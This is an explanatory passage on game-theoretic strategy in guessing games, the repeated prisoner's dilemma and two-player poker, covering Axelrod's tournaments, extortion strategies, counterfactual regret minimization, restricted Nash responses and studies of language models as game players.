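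The positions of the peaks are better evidence than the averages. Nagel's original analysis centred its groups on the numbers the theory predicts, so it risked finding a pattern by assuming it. Nagel and colleagues later let the data determine the position of every group except the one near the equilibrium, and still found the first three levels in both the newspaper and laboratory results.

A player's number still doesn't reliably show how far that player reasoned. Someone who names 22 may have stopped after two steps, or may have followed the argument to 0 and then judged that most people wouldn't. Nagel and colleagues suggest that some players who named 0 assumed everyone else thought as they did.

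### Language models as players

Like human players, a language model in this game has to estimate what the others will name. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models the instructions from 16 earlier human experiments and collected 50 answers to each. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the models' averages ranged from 2.8 for a Llama model to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini. All were well below the students' average of 36.7, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models played in a more sophisticated way than people. But against Nagel's students, the Llama model, which was closest to equilibrium, would have done worst, missing the target by about 22, while GPT-4o mini would have missed it by about 2.

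The models responded to descriptions of their opponents. Claude Sonnet named 8.5 on average when the prompt described people who score high on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and 27.9 when it described low scorers. Gemini Flash went from 0.4 to 24.9, while GPT-4o mini barely moved, from 19.4 to 23.9. In the original experiment, high scorers also named lower numbers. But the prompt described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so the shift may partly reflect the model playing a character.

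All five models missed the safe answer, 0, in the two-player game. The Llama model averaged 0.9 against an opponent from an audience of decision researchers and 18.7 against a first-year student, although 0 is at least as good as any other number against both.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you". Twenty-one guessed lower against AI models than against humans, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against AI. Four others gave the same median answer in all three cases: 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano. Kim interprets the adjustment as a sign of self-awareness, but a model only has to expect AI models to guess differently from humans, and 13 of the 21 had the same median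 against "other AI models" as against models "like you".

A guess of 20 would have been close to the target among Nagel's students but too high among newspaper readers. Guessing 0 can also be a mistake against other AI models. If each of the 28 models had entered its median answer for that case, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. The 13 models with a median of 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median was 5.

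People also change their numbers when they play against AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes had each of the 72 students play against two other students and against two chatbots. The students named 29 on average against each other and 23 against the chatbots, and the share who named 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Some of the drop may come from practice, since the students always faced the chatbots later. Without the session in which the human version came first, the difference shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

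Of the 11 students who named 0 against the chatbots, six explained that the chatbots would reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by sharing the prize. Both chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had named 50. The mistaken forecast did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both name 50.

Models differ widely in how far they reason, partly because of their size. When Alekseenko and colleagues tested Llama models on Nagel's two-thirds game, the average guess fell from 53 for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 18 for the largest (405 billion). The simulation study *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that agents reasoned only at level 0 to 1, below typical human results, though their guesses moved towards 0 over repeated rounds.

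Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and concluded that each size plays at a roughly fixed level. Making a model's answers more random spreads them around that level but doesn't reproduce the human mixture of levels. A researcher who uses copies of one model to stand in for a crowd will therefore respond to the wrong population, even if the average answer is right.

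Fixed levels matter less if a model can work out its opponents' level and respond to it. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested this with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They avoided the standard guessing game because its published results may have been in a model's training data. They also needed games in which every level up to the tenth leads to a different move, which many games don't provide. For example, if two people each claim part of a pile and get nothing when their claims overlap, a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

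When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models usually responded at the right level. When they had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by an amount that varied across games. The errors came from miscounting the opponent's steps of reasoning, and the models chose the best response correctly for the level they inferred.

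## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. If the same two players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before, and the best strategy then depends on the opponent. Researchers call staying quiet "cooperating" and informing "defecting". In the usual scoring, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

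The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over ten rounds, it and two simpler strategies earn these totals against each other:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |

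Suppose a share *x* of a population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat earns 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 21*x* on average, and defection earns 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 + 4*x*. Tit-for-tat does better once *x* exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A defector outscores every tit-for-tat player it meets, by 14 to 9, but tit-for-tat players earn 30 each when they meet.

Tit-for-tat is still not the best response to a population of tit-for-tat players. Someone who knows that a match lasts ten rounds should cooperate for nine and defect in the last, when nobody can retaliate, and score 27 + 5 = 32. If everyone does this, the best response is to defect in the ninth round too, and so on back to the first, much as the guessing game unravels to 0. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) points out that players can cooperate in equilibrium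 only if they are uncertain how many rounds there will be. Most researchers therefore don't tell players when the match will end, or they end it at random.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out how to play the game well. For the first, 14 experts submitted programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated would have earned 600 points each, and two that always defected would have earned 200 each. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won with an average of 504 points, and the runner-up averaged 500.

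Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four qualities. It never defects first (he called this being "nice"), retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and is easy to understand. The scores support the first of these. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

The order among the nice programs depended mostly on two opponents, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against each of them, while the program in seventh place earned 307 and 207. But that program earned 598 points against the random player, while tit-for-tat earned only 441, because copying a random opponent's moves does not exploit it.

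Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, in which the programs did not know how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again, in a field of 63 programs. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's program, which originally came third, won 31 per cent, so it could have won the original tournament with different random numbers. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways of ending a run of mutual retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its opponent looks random or hostile, and defects if so.

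The programs in the second tournament cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the many entrants who knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. The entrants prepared for the population they expected and so created one that suited tit-for-tat.

### How far the result depended on the field and the scoring

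Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the scores of the first tournament (the first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol). They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When only the eight nice programs played each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place, because the kingmakers were excluded.

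Ranking programs by matches won instead of points changes the result even more. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, so it can tie or narrowly lose a match but never win one, and it came last in matches won. Across the 15 programs, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

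Tit-for-tat is also fragile when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave both defecting. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would flip. Cooperation fell to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

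Changes to the field of strategies affect the results most when they are large. Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies at a time to the original 63, in nearly 79 million combinations, and tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time. But in a field of 272 strategies, most of them newer, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place.

### When successful strategies spread

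The mix of strategies in a tournament is fixed, but people and animals may copy strategies that succeed. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* recounts that Axelrod also simulated this process, with successful strategies becoming more common from one generation to the next, and that tit-for-tat won again.

The standard model of such a process is the replicator equation. If *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, *w*ᵢ is that strategy's average payoff and *w̄* is the average payoff of the whole population, then

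d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*).

Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. With only tit-for-tat and defectors, d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(17*x* − 1), where *x* is tit-for-tat's share. Tit-for-tat dies out if it starts at 5 per cent and takes over if it starts at 7 per cent. Researchers also use replicator dynamics to weight each member of a population of trained agents.

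Adding players who always cooperate makes the process less direct. The table starts with equal shares of the three strategies and, in each generation, multiplies every share by the strategy's payoff and divides by the population average:

| Generation | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| 8 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| 16 | 84% | 14% | 2% |

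At first, defection is the best of the three responses to the population, because it earns 50 points against each unconditional cooperator. As the cooperators become scarce, defectors increasingly meet tit-for-tat and each other. After the third generation defectors earn less than tit-for-tat, and after the fourth their share begins to fall.

Such a simulation can only include the strategies it starts with. In 1987 Axelrod let new ones arise by mutation. Each strategy based its moves on the last three rounds, which allows 2⁷⁰ strategies. According to García and van Veelen, strategies resembling tit-for-tat often evolved in his simulations, but cooperation also collapsed into defection and recovered. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reports longer simulations in which win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, won instead. Pavlov repeats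 its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Two Pavlov players recover from an accidental defection within two rounds, but a player who always defects can exploit Pavlov every other round.

### Evolutionary stability

Biologists wanted a test of whether a population that has settled on a strategy will keep it. Write *E*(*I*, *J*) for the payoff of strategy *I* against strategy *J*. *I* is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy *J*, either

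*E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*), or

*E*(*I*, *I*) = *E*(*J*, *I*) and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*).

A few newcomers playing *J* will mostly meet *I*. For *I* to be evolutionarily stable, they must do worse against *I* than the residents do, or do equally well against *I* and worse than the residents against *J*. A Nash equilibrium requires only that newcomers do no better than the residents against *I*.

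Tit-for-tat fails the test because it earns the same as always cooperating when only those two strategies are present, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than 44 per cent of the population, a defector earns more than the 30 points that everyone else gets, and defection can spread. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that the problem is general and casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about how cooperation evolves. A pure strategy playing against itself always produces the same sequence of moves. Another strategy can make exactly those moves and differ only in how it would answer a move that never comes up. The two strategies then earn the same payoff in all four pairings, which the definition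 of evolutionary stability does not allow.

A third strategy can break the tie. Suppose a few people in a tit-for-tat population defect in the first round and play tit-for-tat from then on. Against them, a tit-for-tat player ends up taking turns defecting and earns 25 points in ten rounds. A more patient strategy, which defects only after two defections in a row, earns 27. It does just as well as tit-for-tat against everyone else, so it spreads.

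The argument depends on some situations never arising, but when players can make mistakes, any situation can arise. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. García and van Veelen expect that without mistakes, populations will keep moving between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated the strategies are.

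### The folk theorem

Evolutionary stability is too strict to select a strategy here, and Nash equilibrium is too permissive. Let δ be the chance that a match continues after each round. By the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, every pair of average payoffs that two players can reach together is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

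The players follow an agreed pattern of moves, and if either departs from it, the other defects for the rest of the match. When the pattern is steady cooperation, a player who follows it expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects gets 5 points now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Following the pattern is at least as good as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. With a higher δ, there is also an equilibrium in which one player cooperates in every round and averages 1.5 points, while the other defects in every second round and averages 4.

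These equilibria remain numerous even when players can react only to the opponent's last move. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) studied games in which each player's action adds a separate amount to both payoffs. They found one class of equilibria for every non-empty set of actions, which makes three classes in a game with two actions and seven with three.

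Equilibrium play therefore offers much less guidance than in rock-paper-scissors. Always defecting is an equilibrium strategy and guarantees at least 1 point a round. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent may always defect. To earn 3 points a round, a player needs a partner who will also cooperate, and the theorem does not help predict whether a given partner will.

### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player can control the relation between the two scores. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, called these strategies "zero-determinant", after the mathematics in their proof. Some of them are extortionate. The following strategy, which looks only at the previous round, earns three times as much above the 1 point of mutual defection as its opponent does:

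| Previous round | Own payoff | Opponent's payoff | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simple proof that such a strategy works. In every row, the extortioner's chance of cooperating changes from one round to the next by

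(own payoff − 3 × opponent's payoff + 2)/26.

One strategy sets its probability of cooperating by starting from 1 if it just cooperated, or 0 if it just defected, and adding (own payoff − 3 × opponent's payoff + 2)/26. For example, after both players cooperate and earn 3 each, the probability falls from 1 to 11/13, because (3 − 9 + 2)/26 is −2/13. A probability can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long match these changes average out to zero. The average payoffs must then satisfy own − 1 = 3 × (opponent's − 1), whatever the opponent does.

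The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as fast, so its best response is to cooperate every time. It then averages 1.91 points a round. The extortioner averages 3.73, which is more than either player would get from mutual cooperation.

Extortion works less well in a population because extortioners meet each other. Each one's surplus would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero, so they get 1 point each. They also get 1 point against tit-for-tat, which scores the same as any opponent in a long match. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other, so extortioners can't spread among them. In a population of unconditional cooperators, extortioners earn more than the cooperators while they are rare, but less once they exceed 44 per cent of the population.

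*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) tests a related strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points a round. It beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2, but it earns only 2 points against copies of itself, while Pavlov earns 3 against its own copies. Under the replicator equation, Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting mixture tested, and simulations with 1,024 players gave a similar result.

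Extortion remains effective in the case Press and Dyson considered, where one extortioner faces one opponent that adapts. Hilbe and colleagues found that it can also last when two separate populations play each other and one adapts more slowly. The faster population learns to cooperate, and in one of their simulations the slower population ended up with over 90 per cent of the surplus. People can behave like the faster population. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the matches were long and the volunteers knew that they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones.

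### Strategies trained against a library

Researchers can also search by computer for a good response to a large population. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used an open-source library of more than 170 strategies as training opponents. They developed most of their strategies with an evolutionary algorithm that kept the 10 best of 40 candidates in each generation and produced variants of them, for up to 500 generations. The most successful strategy was a 64-entry table that determines each move from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves.

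Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The lookup table averaged 2.96 points a round and never finished below eighth, while tit-for-tat never won. The best trained strategies never defected first, but they quickly learned to retaliate against weak opponents. They also won few matches. The lookup table outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, while always defecting outscored about 162. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies that won the most matches.

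Most of the opponents in this tournament had also been available for training, and Harper and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. When each move had a 5 per cent chance of flipping, the lookup table dropped out of the top 15. A program that people had designed to cope with such errors won, followed by two strategies trained with errors. Adding opponents mattered less, as the lookup table also came first in the field of 272 that Knight and colleagues assembled. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments of different kinds and found none that did well in all of them.

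### Language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven evolutionary tournaments. Six of these began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. All 24 players met each other, and after each of five phases the strategies with higher scores per move gained copies and the rest lost them. Before every move, each model received the payoffs, the history of the match so far and the chance that the match would end after each round.

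The chance that a match ended after each round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, δ is only 1/4, so the threat of future defection is too weak to sustain steady cooperation. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 copies to 16 and cooperated on 2 per cent of its moves, compared with 85 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96 per cent of its moves and had died out by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

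Different strategies did well in longer matches. When matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. The most successful player, which grew from two copies to seven, was a program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response to the most likely one. In an otherwise identical tournament with older language models, the program reached only three copies, and Pavlov did best with six.

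Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. Rounding also hid small differences. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a third copy, which may be why no strategy gained or lost a copy in one of the tournaments with a 25 per cent chance of ending.

The seventh tournament began with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and the program that estimates its opponent's strategy. All three language models cooperated on more than 92 per cent of their moves. Claude was the most likely to cooperate again after an opponent had exploited it. Gemini, which had hardly cooperated in the shortest matches, finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

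## Poker: exploiting opponents while limiting the risk

In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even, but in poker, many mistakes cost money against any sound strategy, such as folding the best possible hand or calling a bet with a hand that can't win. People and programs both make such mistakes, so equilibrium play wins at two-player poker without any information about the opponent. A strategy aimed at a particular opponent's weaknesses earns much more, but it can also lose heavily. Researchers have developed several ways to collect part of the extra winnings while limiting the possible loss.

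### What equilibrium play earns

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player must call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). After a pass, the second player can pass or bet, and if the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

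Folding a king or calling with a jack is always a mistake. The harder decisions are when to bluff with a jack and when to call with a queen. Passing with a jack costs the first player 1 chip. Betting with it loses 2 chips to a king, and against a queen it wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls. If the second player calls with a queen with probability *c*, a bluff earns on average

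½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3*c*) = −0.5 − 1.5*c*,

which equals the −1 from passing when *c* is 1/3. If the second player calls less often than that, the first player should bluff with every jack, and if more often, with none. In equilibrium the second player calls with exactly a third of queens and, after a pass, bluffs with a third of jacks. The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all of which lose 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Swapping seats cancels this disadvantage.

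Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated what an equilibrium strategy and a best response earn against several weak players, in chips per hand averaged over the two seats:

| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Equilibrium play | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls, even with a king | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calls too much, sometimes even with a jack | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Bets and calls only with a king | 0 | 0.250 |
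| Bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen | 0 | 0.250 |

The first two opponents make mistakes that lose money against the equilibrium strategy. The last two only bluff and call at the wrong rates. An equilibrium player bluffs and calls at rates that make bluffing or not, and calling or folding, equally good for the opponent, so these errors cost the opponent nothing. To profit from them, a player must deviate from the equilibrium. For example, the best response is to bluff with every jack against someone who calls only with a king, and never to bluff against someone who calls with every queen.

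Leduc hold'em, another small test game, adds a second betting round. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player receives one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher private card wins. Leduc offers more ways to lose chips through mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy earned an average of 0.41 chips per hand against eight weak players. The best responses to those players earned an average of 1.53.

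### Counterfactual regret minimization

Full-size poker is much harder to solve. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players bet fixed amounts at each stage. The game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states.

The standard way to compute a poker equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimization, which researchers at the University of Alberta published in 2007. A program plays against itself many times and adds up its regret for each action at each decision point, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy it was using. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. For example, a program that loses the first round of rock-paper-scissors with rock against paper would have earned 1 point more with paper and 2 more with scissors, so in the next round it plays paper a third of the time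 and scissors two thirds.

Poker has many decision points, and some rarely come up. Counterfactual regret minimization weights the regret at each point by the chance that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead there if the player were trying to reach it. That assumption about the player is the "counterfactual" part. The strategies may keep changing from one pass to the next, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average approaches an equilibrium.

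Researchers also shrink the game by treating similar hands as identical. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) used a reduced version of limit hold'em with about 6.45 billion states. The method found a near-equilibrium for it in under ten hours. They measured results in millibets, or thousandths of the bet used in the early rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand, while a strong player can hope to win about 50. Results vary so much from hand to hand that it can take over a million hands to detect a difference of 10 millibets per hand.

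Three milestone programs used versions of this method. In 2015 Cepheus, from Alberta, came so close to equilibrium in two-player limit hold'em that its creators declared the game solved. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat them at the six-player version in 2019. With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy would not guarantee a minimum result. Murgoci and colleagues point out that strong equilibrium-based programs generally ignore what the opponent did in earlier hands.

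### Two ways to pick a winner

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, rewarded exploitation and safety separately. In 2007 AAAI, the artificial intelligence association that hosted it, said programs would be judged on their robustness against any opponent and their ability to win more money from weak ones. The total bankroll rule ranks programs by their winnings against the whole field. The instant run-off rule removes the weakest program, recalculates the results among the rest and repeats, much like the elimination format that Billings planned for rock-paper-scissors.

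The rules often produced different winners. In two-player limit hold'em in 2007, Hyperborean07 won what the organisers then called the "equilibrium" event and Qeqbot won the bankroll event, according to the University of Alberta, whose researchers wrote both programs. In 2010 PULPO won the bankroll event and Rockhopper won the run-off, and neither finished in the top three of the other event (University of Alberta, 2010). Johanson and Bowling noted that in the two years before their paper, the bankroll winners had lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest to finish first.

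In the 2017 no-limit competition, PokerBot5 came second in the bankroll ranking but fifth in the run-off, as Waugh (2017) reported in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*. In the bankroll ranking, it won an average of 327 thousandths of a big blind (the standard bet) per hand, so close to the winner's 330 that luck could explain the gap. In the run-off, it lost an average of 209 to the four programs above it. Intermission won both events, so the two aims don't always conflict.

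The margins between the top programs were so small that in 2016 the organisers ran extra matches to separate the top four. They then discovered that all of these matches had used the same sequence of cards, and Waugh (2016) withdrew the results in *ACPC 2016*.

### Restricted Nash response

Programs built to exploit an opponent usually start from a model of the opponent's strategy. If the model is wrong, the best response to it may do badly. One solution is to prepare for an opponent who follows the model only some of the time. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, gave the example of a rival program that its designer has probably improved since the last match. One might expect the new version to play 75 per cent of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way.

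They turned this into a modified game. With probability *p*, the opponent must play the modelled strategy. Otherwise, the opponent can play anything, including the most damaging reply, and the player can't tell which case applies. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is a restricted Nash response. It is the strategy *x* that maximises

*p* × *u*(*x*, model) + (1 − *p*) × minᵧ *u*(*x*, *y*).

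When *p* is 0, this gives ordinary equilibrium play, and when *p* is 1, it gives a best response to the model. The formula has the same form as the weighted score for the rock-paper-scissors programs.

In the club where half the members play rock and a quarter each play paper and scissors, three strategies matter:

| Chance *p* that the model holds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain against the club | Exploitability |
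|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

In the modified game, playing each move a third of the time scores 0 whatever *p* is. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds scores *p*/6 − (1 − *p*)/3, which is positive when *p* exceeds 2/3. Always playing paper scores *p*/4 − (1 − *p*), which is higher than both when *p* exceeds 8/9. The first two strategies tie at *p* = 2/3 and the last two tie at *p* = 8/9, as do mixtures of the tied strategies.

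The restricted response is a better compromise than alternating between the other two strategies. A player who always plays paper in a randomly chosen third of rounds and plays evenly in the rest has the same exploitability, 1/3, but gains only 1/12, half as much. The restricted response replaces all of its scissors with paper because scissors loses to rock, the club's most common move. It keeps all of its rock because rock beats scissors, the move that a hostile opponent would use against paper.

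Johanson and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, no strategy with exploitability at most ε earns more against the model. The response already gives up the full ε to the free opponent in the modified game. A strategy that was no more exploitable and earned more against the model would therefore score higher in that game, but the response is optimal there by assumption.

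### Exploiting poker programs

To measure how fragile ordinary best responses are, Johanson and colleagues computed one against each of seven poker programs. They typically recorded 5 million hands of a program's play, turned the frequency of its actions into a model and solved for the best response in a simplified version of the game. They then played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5. For the restricted responses, they set *p* so that the exploitability was close to 100 millibets per hand. In the table, "field" is the average result against all eight opponents, including the target:

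| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, against field | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, against field | CFR5, against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
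| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The best responses beat the programs they targeted but lost 42 of their 49 matches against other opponents. A60 plays so badly that the best response to it wins 2,170 millibets per hand, nearly three times what a player gains from an opponent who always folds. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, by up to 557 millibets per hand.

A small change in the opponent also reduced the best response's winnings much more than the restricted response's. S1239 and S1399 come from the same equilibrium-finding method and differ only in how long it ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75 millibets, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, compared with 111 for the one built for S1239.

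Restricted responses gave up most of the possible winnings against A60 and A80 because their exploitability was held near 100. In return, their largest loss was 45 millibets per hand, against CFR5. CFR5, the safe strategy, beat all seven programs and averaged 56 against the field, including 0 against itself. Only four of the seven restricted responses averaged more, even though the field was weak.

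The same results illustrate the competition's two scoring rules. The restricted response to A60 earned 78 against these opponents, so it would rank above CFR5 on total bankroll. If the weak programs dropped out and only these two remained, it would lose to CFR5 by 45.

Real opponents rarely match a prepared model exactly, so Johanson and colleagues built a program that held four prepared responses and learned during a 1,000-hand match which one earned the most. They tested it against the four programs it had prepared for and two unfamiliar ones, which had placed second and third in the 2006 competition's bankroll event. With restricted responses, the program won more from the two unfamiliar opponents than a near-equilibrium strategy did. It did poorly against them when it used pure best responses instead. Its average against the four familiar opponents was then good, but only because of its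 result against A80, and it did worse than the near-equilibrium strategy against the other three.

### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

Using a single value of *p* treats every part of the model as equally reliable. After a million observed hands, a program has plenty of data on how an opponent plays common situations but may have seen rare ones only once or never. In the original method, the model defaulted to an opponent who always calls in any situation that had not come up.

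Johanson and Bowling tested this with Orange, a program that plays too aggressively but is still close to equilibrium. As they raised *p*, the responses earned more against the model of Orange, but at high values they did markedly worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the responses more exploitable and less profitable, so equilibrium play would have been better. The method worked with data from Orange's games against a simple program that never folds and so forces opponents into many different situations. Data from Orange playing against itself was useless because both copies avoided the same situations.

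Their solution, data-biased response, replaces the single *p* with a separate probability for each decision point. In one version, the opponent must follow the model with probability

*P*max × *n*/10, up to a limit of *P*max,

where *n* is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act at that point. With *P*max at 0.9, four observations give 0.36, and ten or more give 0.9. Where there are no observations, the probability is 0 and the opponent can do anything, so the program prepares for the worst there.

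This version did not overfit even with *P*max at 1, and it produced useful responses from Orange's games against itself. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the responses earned very little extra, but they were only slightly more exploitable as long as *P*max stayed below 1. A version that set the probability to 0 for unseen situations but trusted the model fully after a single observation still overfitted, because one observation is little evidence of how often an opponent calls.

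### Risking only what opponents have given away

Both kinds of response accept a possible loss from the start. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that in a repeated game a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking any loss overall. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), Milec, Kovařík and Lisý summarise the rule as tracking the profit from the opponent's mistakes and never risking more than that amount.

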